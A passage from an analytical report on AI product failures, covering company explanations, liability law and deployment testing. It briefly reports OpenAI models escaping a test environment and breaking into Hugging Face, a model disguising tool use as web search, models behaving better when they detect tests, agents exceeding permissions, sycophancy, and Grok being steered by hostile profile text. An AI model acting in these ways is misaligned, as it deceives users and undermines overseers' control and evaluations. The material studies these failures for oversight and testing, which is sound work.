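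| | xAI, May 2025 | xAI, July 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change named | The prompt, without the text | Yes, with the text | One reward signal; other changes only in outline | Three changes, with the prompt line quoted |
| Times | Start only | Start and duration | Dates of release and rollback | Start and end dates |
| Ablation | None | Mentioned, without figures | None | One result, a 3% drop |
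| Ruled out | Nothing | The model, since other Grok services were unaffected | Little | The API and the software that runs the model |
| Repeatable | No | Partly: the lines are public, the test threads are not | No: OpenAI withdrew the weights | Partly: the line and the effort setting are public, the evaluations are not |

By this measure, Anthropic's account is the best and xAI's first account is the worst. OpenAI's is somewhere between, and the company labelled its diagnosis an early assessment. Willison (2025) called a shorter explanation that OpenAI had published a few days earlier "relatively thin", but compared the longer one to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a breakdown. A first explanation is often provisional, so it is worth checking whether the company has replaced it.

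A detailed account can still leave a company's motives unclear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It later said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit. Some customers suspected that the company was running short of computing power and rationing it. Anthropic acknowledged that computing power was scarce across the industry but denied purposely degrading its models. Its technical report can't establish the motive, because a lower effort setting both shortens waiting times and saves computing power. The checklist tests whether a change had the claimed effect, but finding out why the company made the change requires other evidence, such as internal messages.

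The cause also has to be large enough to explain the damage. Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec, said the quality of Claude's code had dropped 47%, according to Nolan. Anthropic's 3% figure comes from one evaluation of one of the three changes, so it doesn't contradict Kennedy's. But Anthropic published no figure for the other two, and readers can't tell whether all three changes together explain what users experienced.

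It also helps to compare a company's explanation with its earlier ones. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that xAI's May 2025 explanation was its second of this kind in three months, after it blamed an employee for an edit in February. One such edit may be bad luck, but after a second, the more important question is why a single employee could still change a public bot's prompt without review.

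In July 2025, US lawmakers asked xAI which of the checks promised in May it had put in place, and whether it had followed its usual process for the update of 4 July (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*). xAI's public account of the July fault describes how old instructions got into the prompt but not who reviewed the update.

DiResta, who studies online manipulation, argued after the May episode that companies should disclose when they adjust a model's behaviour by hand and keep audit trails for its outputs. With such records, outsiders would depend less on the company's own account of events. DiResta also worried that xAI's new practice of publishing its prompts could be "transparency theater" that would end if it embarrassed Musk.

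### What each side gains

A developer gains by blaming a prompt, because a prompt is easy to replace, while the weights are expensive to replace and usually run in many other products. xAI also sold its Grok models to businesses, so a fault confined to the bot on X was much better news for those customers than a fault in the model. Anthropic had a similar interest in reporting that its API was unaffected. Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's account and wrote that the models "were not to blame". The dates and the ablation support that, but Anthropic had added the harmful length limit because the model itself, Opus 4.7, was too wordy.

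Of the four explanations, only OpenAI's attributes the failure to training. That makes it somewhat more credible, because the admission is damaging to the company. But OpenAI had already withdrawn the new weights when it gave this explanation, so it could hardly have blamed the prompt.

A deployer that rents its model has the opposite incentive. In 2023 two developers in Shanghai launched AlienChat, a companion chatbot built on foreign models. A court later convicted them of producing pornographic material for profit. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that on appeal their side argued that the foreign models were already prone to sexual replies, that technical experts had confirmed this, and that too much was being demanded of a start-up that hadn't built the base model. But one developer's prompt told the model that "explicit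 sexual content" was expected.

The lower court relied on a sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, of which 3,618, or 29%, contained obscene material. That figure doesn't show how much the prompt contributed, which could be tested by running the same models on the same user messages with and without the line. If the rate stayed near 29% without it, the result would support the defence's argument about the cause, but the developers would still have chosen the model and sold the product.

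A reader can reasonably expect more evidence for an explanation that suits the company than for one that hurts it, even though the explanation that suits the company may well be true.

### Is a bad prompt the organisation's fault?

The argument for holding the organisation responsible is that it chose the text, had the chance to review it, and shipped it, while users couldn't see it. *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, argues that a provocative chatbot results from more human interference, not less, and that its makers should take responsibility. An unauthorised edit does little to change this, because the organisation also decides who can edit the text.

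Harmful instructions can also be deliberate. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products as either protecting users or working against them. About 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users, such as an order never to admit to being an AI. If a chatbot obeys that order and deceives someone, it is working as its operator intended.

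The reply is that a model is itself defective if one line in its prompt can overturn its behavior. Operators edit prompts constantly and will sometimes make mistakes, so a safe model needs to tolerate some of them. Full Fact partly supports this view. It points out that no engineer can consider every possible input when testing a prompt, and expects prompt changes to alter a chatbot's style more than its fundamentals.

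How strongly a bad output points to a defect in the model depends on the instruction behind it. AlienChat's prompt called for the content that the model produced. A model has to follow instructions to be useful, so obeying that one is weak evidence of a defect, unless the developer had promised that the model would refuse. If an instruction to be concise made a chatbot abusive, the model would clearly be at fault. The lines that xAI blamed in July 2025 fall between these cases. They called for Grok to match the tone of a post, which is risky in a hostile thread, but not for it to praise Hitler. The original GPT-4.1 stayed well behaved under nearly the same wording, but Dubiński and colleagues tested it only on ordinary questions.

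The dispute makes little difference to who is responsible in xAI's case, because xAI supplied both the model and the prompt. It matters more for the hotel and the model's developer, since either could have prevented the failure and each can blame the other. Both can also be at fault, because the hotel can write a careless prompt and the developer can sell a model that fails too easily when a prompt is flawed.

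In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Commentators disagreed about the incident along similar lines. Fortune (2026) described models carrying out a plan of their own, while Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* mainly blamed poor monitoring and harness engineering.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death in November 2022. Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The same reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt booked at full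 price and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the company was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

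To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that the company had given it negligently, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. The tribunal found that Moffatt had shown all of this and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

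The tribunal reached this result without asking what had caused the false answer, so the customer didn't need to know which part of the chatbot had failed. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the ruling mentions neither a system prompt nor a language model. Because the standard was reasonable care, a company with good testing records might be able to defend itself, but Air Canada offered no such evidence.

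Withholding evidence can also count against a company. Air Canada disputed the amount of the loss but never produced the bereavement fare. The tribunal assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. An adjudicator might infer the same about a company that blames a prompt but refuses to produce it, although the tribunal drew this inference only about the fare.

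The ruling has limited authority. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a note to other private law specialists, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision, but treats it as a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

### Does liability follow the system prompt?

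Lin and colleagues write that a ruling, the AlienChat conviction, has "established that legal responsibility flows to whoever controls the system prompt". They cite the Air Canada ruling only for its finding that the company had not taken reasonable care. They also list the Air Canada case among failures that better prompts could have made less harmful, but nothing in the ruling shows that the company's chatbot had a system prompt.

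The AlienChat case doesn't establish their rule either. The lower court did rely on its finding that the developers had written and modified the prompts to get around the model's ethical constraints. But the defendants also built the app and made money from it, so the court didn't need to decide whether control of the prompt would have been enough. The case was a criminal one about pornography, and reports don't mention any charge against the makers of the underlying models. The conviction isn't final. The appeal court adjourned in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions on the technology, and *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026) reported in April that the case was still under appeal.

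If someone controlled the prompt, that is good evidence that they could have prevented the failure. Whether they are liable depends on the applicable law and on what else they did.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The hotel chain wrote the prompt and harness and launched the assistant under its own name, so it is probably the provider of that system, while the developer is the provider of the model. A hotel that only switched on a finished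 product would normally be a deployer. One organisation can be both a provider and a deployer, according to the law firm Shoosmiths.

The strictest duties, which apply to high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, are not yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

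Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a deployer can become a provider in any of the three ways listed in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The definition refers to the whole AI system, so a new system prompt could qualify even if the model's weights stay the same.

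The original provider must then tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Investigators of the Grok failures had neither this information nor this access.

Responsibility is less settled when a company fine-tunes someone else's model. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the European Commission's guidelines make clear that not every modification makes a company the provider of a new model, but they don't specify who must ensure that smaller modifications comply with the AI Act.

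One new rule treats providers and deployers differently. From 2 December 2026, the July amendments ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick explains that the ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems without reasonable safeguards where such output is foreseeable and reproducible. Cooley notes that the ban applies to deployers only if they use the system for that purpose. A provider can therefore break the law by releasing a product with a weak filter, even if it did not intend the product to generate such images.

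#### Reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because this definition is based on the result, a failure caused by a prompt counts just as much as one caused by the weights.

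Providers of high-risk systems will have to report such incidents and investigate them. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), they must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect the search for causes. xAI and OpenAI both changed their prompts or weights within days, as most companies would, so providers will need to plan how to stop the harm while keeping the evidence. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a deployer that discovers a serious incident has 24 hours to tell the provider. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the provider's duties pass to the deployer, according to Freshfields.

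An ordinary chatbot that insults people is probably not a high-risk system, so these rules may never cover a case like Grok's. The Act has separate incident duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The July amendments put the Commission's AI Office in charge of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include Grok. A single authority can therefore examine both the model and the configuration.

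### Would California's SB 53 cover a bad prompt?

California's SB 53 applies to developers of AI models, not to businesses that deploy them (MultiState, 2025). It covers only companies that train frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

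| Critical safety incident | Could a faulty prompt cause one? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, change to or theft of the weights, resulting in death or injury | Hardly, since a prompt is not part of the weights |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | Yes, if the harm is large enough and of a listed kind |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Possibly; the law does not define loss of control |
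| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly, but not in a test designed to produce this |

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

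xAI called the edit of May 2025 an "unauthorized modification", which sounds like the first row, but it was a change to a prompt and there were no reports of deaths or injuries. The July posts don't fit any row either. GPT-4o's flattery may have contributed to serious harm, but it would be hard to describe as a loss of control. So the law could reach a failure caused by a prompt, but it would not have reached any of the chatbot failures discussed here. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that lawmakers narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually result in harm, which leaves out many near misses.

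The law gives developers another reason to blame the configuration. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". A developer could therefore argue that a customer's harness caused the damage. A swap test could strengthen that argument by showing that other models did the same thing in the same harness, but it wouldn't be conclusive, since all of those models might have contributed.

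The public would learn little from the reports anyway, because they are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from January 2027. The reporting law also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and, for the largest developers, compliance with their own safety frameworks. The ban would therefore not cover a misleading explanation of why a chatbot insulted people.

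## Testing the whole product before and during release

Before a release, testers have no bad replies to investigate and can't know which part of the product will fail, so they have to test the product as users will receive it. They also have to keep measuring afterwards, because some failures are too rare for any practical test to find. The table gives the steps in order.

| Step | Catches | Misses |
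|---|---|---|
| Freeze the exact configuration | Differences between what testers ran and what users get | Outside material that keeps changing, such as search results |
| Build tests from real and hostile threads | Faults that need a certain history, tone or retrieved text | Uses and attacks that nobody has thought of |
| Run the tests on the public build | Faults that a staff version hides | Failures too rare for the number of replies |
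| Repeat them after every change | Old faults that return, and new ones of a known kind | New kinds of fault |
| Release to a small share of users first | Faults that only real use brings out | Harm that builds up slowly |
| Watch the replies | Rare faults, and changes in how people use the product | Failures that the monitor doesn't recognise and nobody reports |
| Be able to roll back | Nothing by itself, but it shortens every failure | Harm already done, such as deleted files |

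### Freezing what users will get

A frozen configuration is a saved, numbered copy of everything that affects the output: the weights identifier, the complete system prompt with its tool descriptions, the harness build, the settings, the filters and the routing rule. Test results apply only to the configuration tested, and any edit creates a new configuration with its own number.

Results from testing the model alone through the API may not apply to the product, although this testing is cheaper. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that changing the harness moved pass rates by at most 8 points, but that each harness failed in its own way, so it recommends testing each pairing of harness and model. The API also may not give access to a bare model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes that xAI's published prompts include text that the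 company inserts ahead of requests sent to Grok through its API.

Search results, threads and users' stored memories change every day, so testers have to save copies and replay them. This makes the tests repeatable, but they won't include a page that appears next week.

### Replaying real conversations

A product's own recent traffic is a good source of realistic tests. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses this traffic in a method called deployment simulation. The software takes a conversation that a user had with the current model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new ones. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.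 Once the model is released, OpenAI grades real traffic in the same way to check the forecast.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay on GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. They focused on kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, replay was right 84% of the time.

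The forecasts of exact rates were rougher, typically off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool and presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This should have reproduced the real rates, but several came out wrong, so the test environment must have differed from the product. They suspect the software that generated the test replies, which differed from the software that serves users. OpenAI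 has since dealt with that difference. Before trusting a test of a new version, any company can run the same check by replaying the current version and checking that it reproduces the known failure rate.

Replay also makes tests harder for the model to detect, which matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would with users. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled nearly all the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones.

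An agent can't safely replay old work with real tools, since it might send real emails. OpenAI instead has another model simulate the tools' responses. A judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time when that model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool calls. Without that access, the rate was 11.6%.

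Outsiders don't have a company's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would behave better, and they were right 63.9% of the time. That is weak evidence about any single release.

The study left out business customers, the API and conversations with attached files. It also generated only one reply per conversation. Simulating more turns had not improved the forecasts for ChatGPT in early trials, but it might improve them for a bot that posts in public threads. Grok's bad replies in July 2025 became part of the context for the next question, and a test that stops after one reply can't show that kind of escalation.

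### Adding attacks, long histories and whole runs

Last week's traffic contains only the attacks people tried that week. In August 2026, according to IBTimes UK (2026), users got Grok to repeat text from their own X profiles, including baseless accusations against Elon Musk and a call for his assassination. Reviewing the system prompt could not have revealed this text, because users had written it. Testers therefore need to plant hostile text everywhere the harness reads from, including profiles, threads, web pages, file names and stored memories.

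Tests also need to recreate the conditions in which earlier products failed. Claude Code's memory bug occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour. Summer Yue's email agent failed after the harness had condensed a long history. Testing only short, new conversations would have missed both failures.

Simulated users can supply longer conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests the agent that handles questions about its cards in Brazil. A model plays a customer and replies to the agent, while other software generates made-up results for the agent's tool calls. Before testing a change, the team writes down what it expects the change to improve and what result would count as a pass. It then runs the current and new versions on the same mix of situations. Only versions that pass go on to a live A/B test.

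The team screened 29 configurations this way in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In a later live test, the selected model raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 8.82 percentage points. So the screening picked a good candidate, although the live test can't show whether the screening rejected better ones. Simulated and real scores rose and fell together across versions, but there were only four versions to compare. Since the tool results were invented, a fault in the bank's real card system would not have appeared in the simulations.

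Tests of agents need to check what the agent did as well as its final answer, because an agent can return a correct answer after reading records it had no permission to open. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, which runs agents through 210 tasks and records every tool call, file access and message between agents. The recording happens outside the agent, so the agent can't leave anything out. Finishing the task was a poor guide to whether the agent had stayed within its permissions, and violations accumulated as runs grew longer. The tasks take work to prepare, because each has on average about 55 entries specifying whether an agent in a given role may or should use a given tool.

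### How many replies to test

If each reply fails with probability p, the chance that n independent replies are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test still leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Clean replies | Failure rate still plausible | Bad replies a day at that rate, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
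| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A company that wants to rule out a bad-reply rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher needs about 30,000 clean replies. Even at a rate just below 1 in 10,000, a large public bot could still publish nearly 100 bad replies a day. The table also assumes that the grader catches every bad reply. If it catches only half of them, the company needs twice as many clean replies.

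Replaying the same thread many times does not produce independent tests. Suppose a bot always fails in 1 thread out of 1,000 and never in the rest. Testers who replay 300 threads 100 times each collect 30,000 replies, but have a 74% chance of missing every bad thread. With 30,000 different threads, they would expect 30 failures.

Which threads the testers choose matters even more. Suppose 1% of a bot's threads are hostile, and the bot is abusive in 5% of those and nowhere else. Overall, 1 reply in 2,000 is abusive, or 500 a day if the bot posts a million. A random sample of 1,000 threads has a 61% chance of missing the abuse entirely, while a sample of 100 hostile threads has less than a 1% chance of missing it. A sample with no hostile threads would miss it at any size. To estimate the overall rate, the testers multiply the rate of abuse in hostile threads by the share of all threads that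 are hostile.

Measuring a loss of quality takes a different formula. For success rates p₁ and p₂, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts with each version. For a fall from 70% to 67%, this gives about 3,750. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number, because only the tasks on which they differ carry information. If the new version fails 6.5% of tasks that the old one solved, and solves 3.5% that the old one failed, about 870 tasks are enough.

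For rare failures, the same formula gives sample sizes that few companies could afford. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 replies per version, so a change that small will usually show up only after release.

### Repeating the tests after every change

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed regression suite, a compact set of test cases that includes past failures. The suite runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or most of the stored documents change. It checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks and bias, but doesn't require the outputs to match the old ones word for word.

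An overall score can hide damage to one group of cases, as it did when Gringras added a critic to the harness. *CASPER* (2026) therefore groups related cases into slices and fails the new version if any slice scores below a threshold, such as the previous version's score. A threshold based on the previous score needs a margin, because otherwise chance alone would push nearly half of an unchanged product's slices below it.

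Ordinary software tests don't replace testing the whole product. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, with the same model on the same 50 programming tasks. The project's automated checks had missed every example of lost quality that they document. Changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages the context were most often followed by a loss. Changes to security and add-ons were usually harmless.

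How much quality varied between releases is less certain. *Don't Blame the Model*, a blog post about the study, reports that the share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%. Each release was tested on only 100 attempts, two per task, so much of the spread could be chance. The rise in cost is clearer, since later releases used about 70% more tokens per task.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined the development of five coding agents, which averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, too many for a full test each time. A practical compromise is to run the small suite on every change, and the large one before any wide release and whenever the weights, the prompt or the handling of context changes. Testers should keep some threads out of both suites until the final check, because developers who see the same cases every day end up tailoring their fixes to those cases.

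#### Which combinations to run

Five changes that can each be on or off make 2⁵ = 32 versions of the product. Testing each version 3,750 times would take 120,000 runs.

Testers first run the current version and the complete new version. If the new version fails, they can retest it with one change left out at a time, and then with pairs left out. If it passes, the other combinations matter only if somebody will use them. This is the case when users can switch features on and off, when different groups receive the changes in different orders, or when the company may have to withdraw one change and keep the other four.

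When many combinations will be in use, a covering array like Mason's saves most of the work. The seven versions below cover all four combinations of old and new for every pair of changes from A to E.

| Version | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (current) | Old | Old | Old | Old | Old |
| 2 | New | Old | Old | New | New |
| 3 | New | New | Old | Old | New |
| 4 | New | New | New | Old | Old |
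| 5 | Old | New | New | New | Old |
| 6 | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| 7 (complete) | New | New | New | New | New |

The array can miss a fault that occurs only with three particular settings, such as A and C new while B is old. Testers should add any combination they have reason to suspect, such as two changes that both affect tone.

Making fewer changes at once also helps. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends testing a new model with the existing prompt before editing the prompt. Anthropic instead released its limit on answer length together with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), every edit to the harness comes with a prediction of what it will change, and the next round of tests checks that prediction. An edit that improves the score for an unexpected reason deserves a closer look.

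### Releasing in stages and watching the replies

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first. The next table is for a hypothetical bot that sends a million replies a day, with a fault in 1 reply out of 10,000.

| Share of users | Bad replies a day | Time for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3 days |
| 10% | 10 | 7 hours |
| 100% | 100 | 43 minutes |

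If the company notices only one bad reply in ten, the times in the last column are all ten times as long. The time at 1% of users would be a month.

Each stage of a release has to last longer than it takes to notice a fault. OpenAI gave all users its flattering version of GPT-4o within two days and recognized the problem only two days later. A soak period, a minimum wait before a change goes to more users, prevents a fault from spreading this way if it is long enough and someone is measuring something that would reveal the fault.

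A staged release also allows a fair comparison, because users chosen at random to get the new version can be compared with users who still have the old one on the same day. Comparing this week's replies with last month's is misleading. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI edited the system prompt and made other adjustments in the meantime.

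Monitoring has to cover the content of replies. When Grok Lite produced gibberish in August 2026, the company pointed to a status page that listed every service as operational, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Such pages usually measure whether servers are responding normally, and Grok's presumably were. A program that graded even a few hundred random replies an hour could have detected the gibberish if it was common, and user complaints can reveal gibberish when it is rare. Anthropic says it was able to find the faults in Claude Code because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

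### Patch, rollback or retraining

Once monitoring shows a fault, the company has to choose a repair, often before it knows the cause.

| Repair | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature off | xAI disabled the Grok bot after about 16 hours in July 2025 | Stops all new harm | Users lose the product |
| Patch the prompt | OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt on the Sunday night | Takes minutes | Leaves the cause in place, and may disturb other behaviour |
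| Roll back | OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o from Monday, in about 24 hours | Returns to a version with known behaviour | Loses improvements and brings back old faults |
| Retrain | OpenAI removed the goblin reward and filtered its training data | Can remove a fault from the weights | Slow, and may create new faults |

A prompt patch is quick because it only changes text, so it is a sensible way to limit the harm while the company prepares a rollback. But it is still a prompt change made in a hurry, usually with little testing. After Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI's first prompt update moved Grok's political answers sharply to the left, and the company reversed it days later. Even in an emergency, a company can run the small regression suite before a patch goes live.

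A rollback is cleaner, because the company already knows how the old version behaves in use. OpenAI's rollback took a day because the company had to keep the service stable while it switched. Keeping the previous version running for a small share of users would make a rollback faster and also provide the comparison group. A rollback can fail if the tools or stored data have changed since the old version ran, so the company has to rehearse it. The company also has to deal with the notes that the faulty version saved to users' memories and the replies it posted in threads, because these will go back into the restored version's context.

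If the fault is in the weights and going back to older weights doesn't fix it, only retraining can remove it. This can take months, and OpenAI's fixes for the goblins came too late for GPT-5.5. Retraining can also hide a fault instead of removing it, as it did in some of the models Dubiński and colleagues tested. The retrained model is a new product, so it has to go through the whole procedure again.

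After a serious public failure, it is usually best to switch the feature off or patch it within the hour, roll back within a day, and retrain only after finding out what the weights contributed. If a company can't roll back a change, it should hesitate to release it to everyone.

### Have the new controls worked?

xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced new controls after their failures.

| Company | Main controls announced |
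|---|---|
| xAI, May 2025 | Publish prompts; no prompt edits without review; a team watching round the clock |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Let bad behaviour block a launch even if the numbers look good; test for flattery; sometimes let volunteers try a model early |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Test every prompt change on each model; remove lines singly; soak periods and gradual rollout; more staff on the public build |

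xAI's controls have the worst record. Less than two months after the company promised them, a code update added old instructions to Grok's prompt, and the bot ran with them for 16 hours. A review that covers edits to the prompt file may never see a change like that, because the text came in through the code. The promised monitoring team, if it was working by then, didn't stop the posts quickly.

Publication seems to have lapsed as well. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed the last update to its published Grok prompts as 18 November 2025, though the company had updated six other projects there in August and September. The American Bazaar reports that xAI released a new foundation model in July 2026, and the prompts are unlikely to have stayed the same through that release. Automatic publication, which Willison had called for a year earlier, would have prevented the gap.

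The Future of Life Institute found that, as of November 2025, only two of eight companies, xAI and Anthropic, published any system prompts for their main models. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model, which could give regulators a copy even when the public doesn't have one.

OpenAI has published the most evidence about its testing. Deployment simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, and the company reports that the method has informed its release decisions. But OpenAI hasn't named a launch that it stopped or delayed as a result. When it found the goblin habit in GPT-5.5, it patched the prompt. That was a reasonable response to a harmless habit, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a harmful one that users liked.

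Anthropic's controls closely match the failures it had. Testing each prompt change on each model makes sense because a harness tuned for one model often works less well with another, as *Agentic Harness Engineering* points out. Anthropic also restricts changes meant for one model to that model, though this gives it more versions to test. Soak periods are less certain to help, because the length limit had already passed several weeks of internal testing. More time with the same narrow tests would probably not have revealed the harm.

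The company tested one improvement against a past failure. It gave its automated code reviewer the change that had caused the memory bug, together with all the relevant code. The reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This is a single case, and the company chose it knowing it contained a bug, so it is weak evidence of how many false alarms the tool would raise or how many other bugs it would miss.

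Lin and colleagues would go further by having independent auditors review system prompts before release and certify those that pass. They found that 98.9% of the products they studied had at least one instruction that protects users, but only about 24% covered all eight of their areas of concern. An auditor could catch an order to deceive users just by reading the prompt, but that would not show how a model reacts to the text in a hostile thread, and a certificate would apply only until the next edit. An audit would be more useful if it also covered the company's test records, including the threads used, the number of replies and the failures the company decided to accept.
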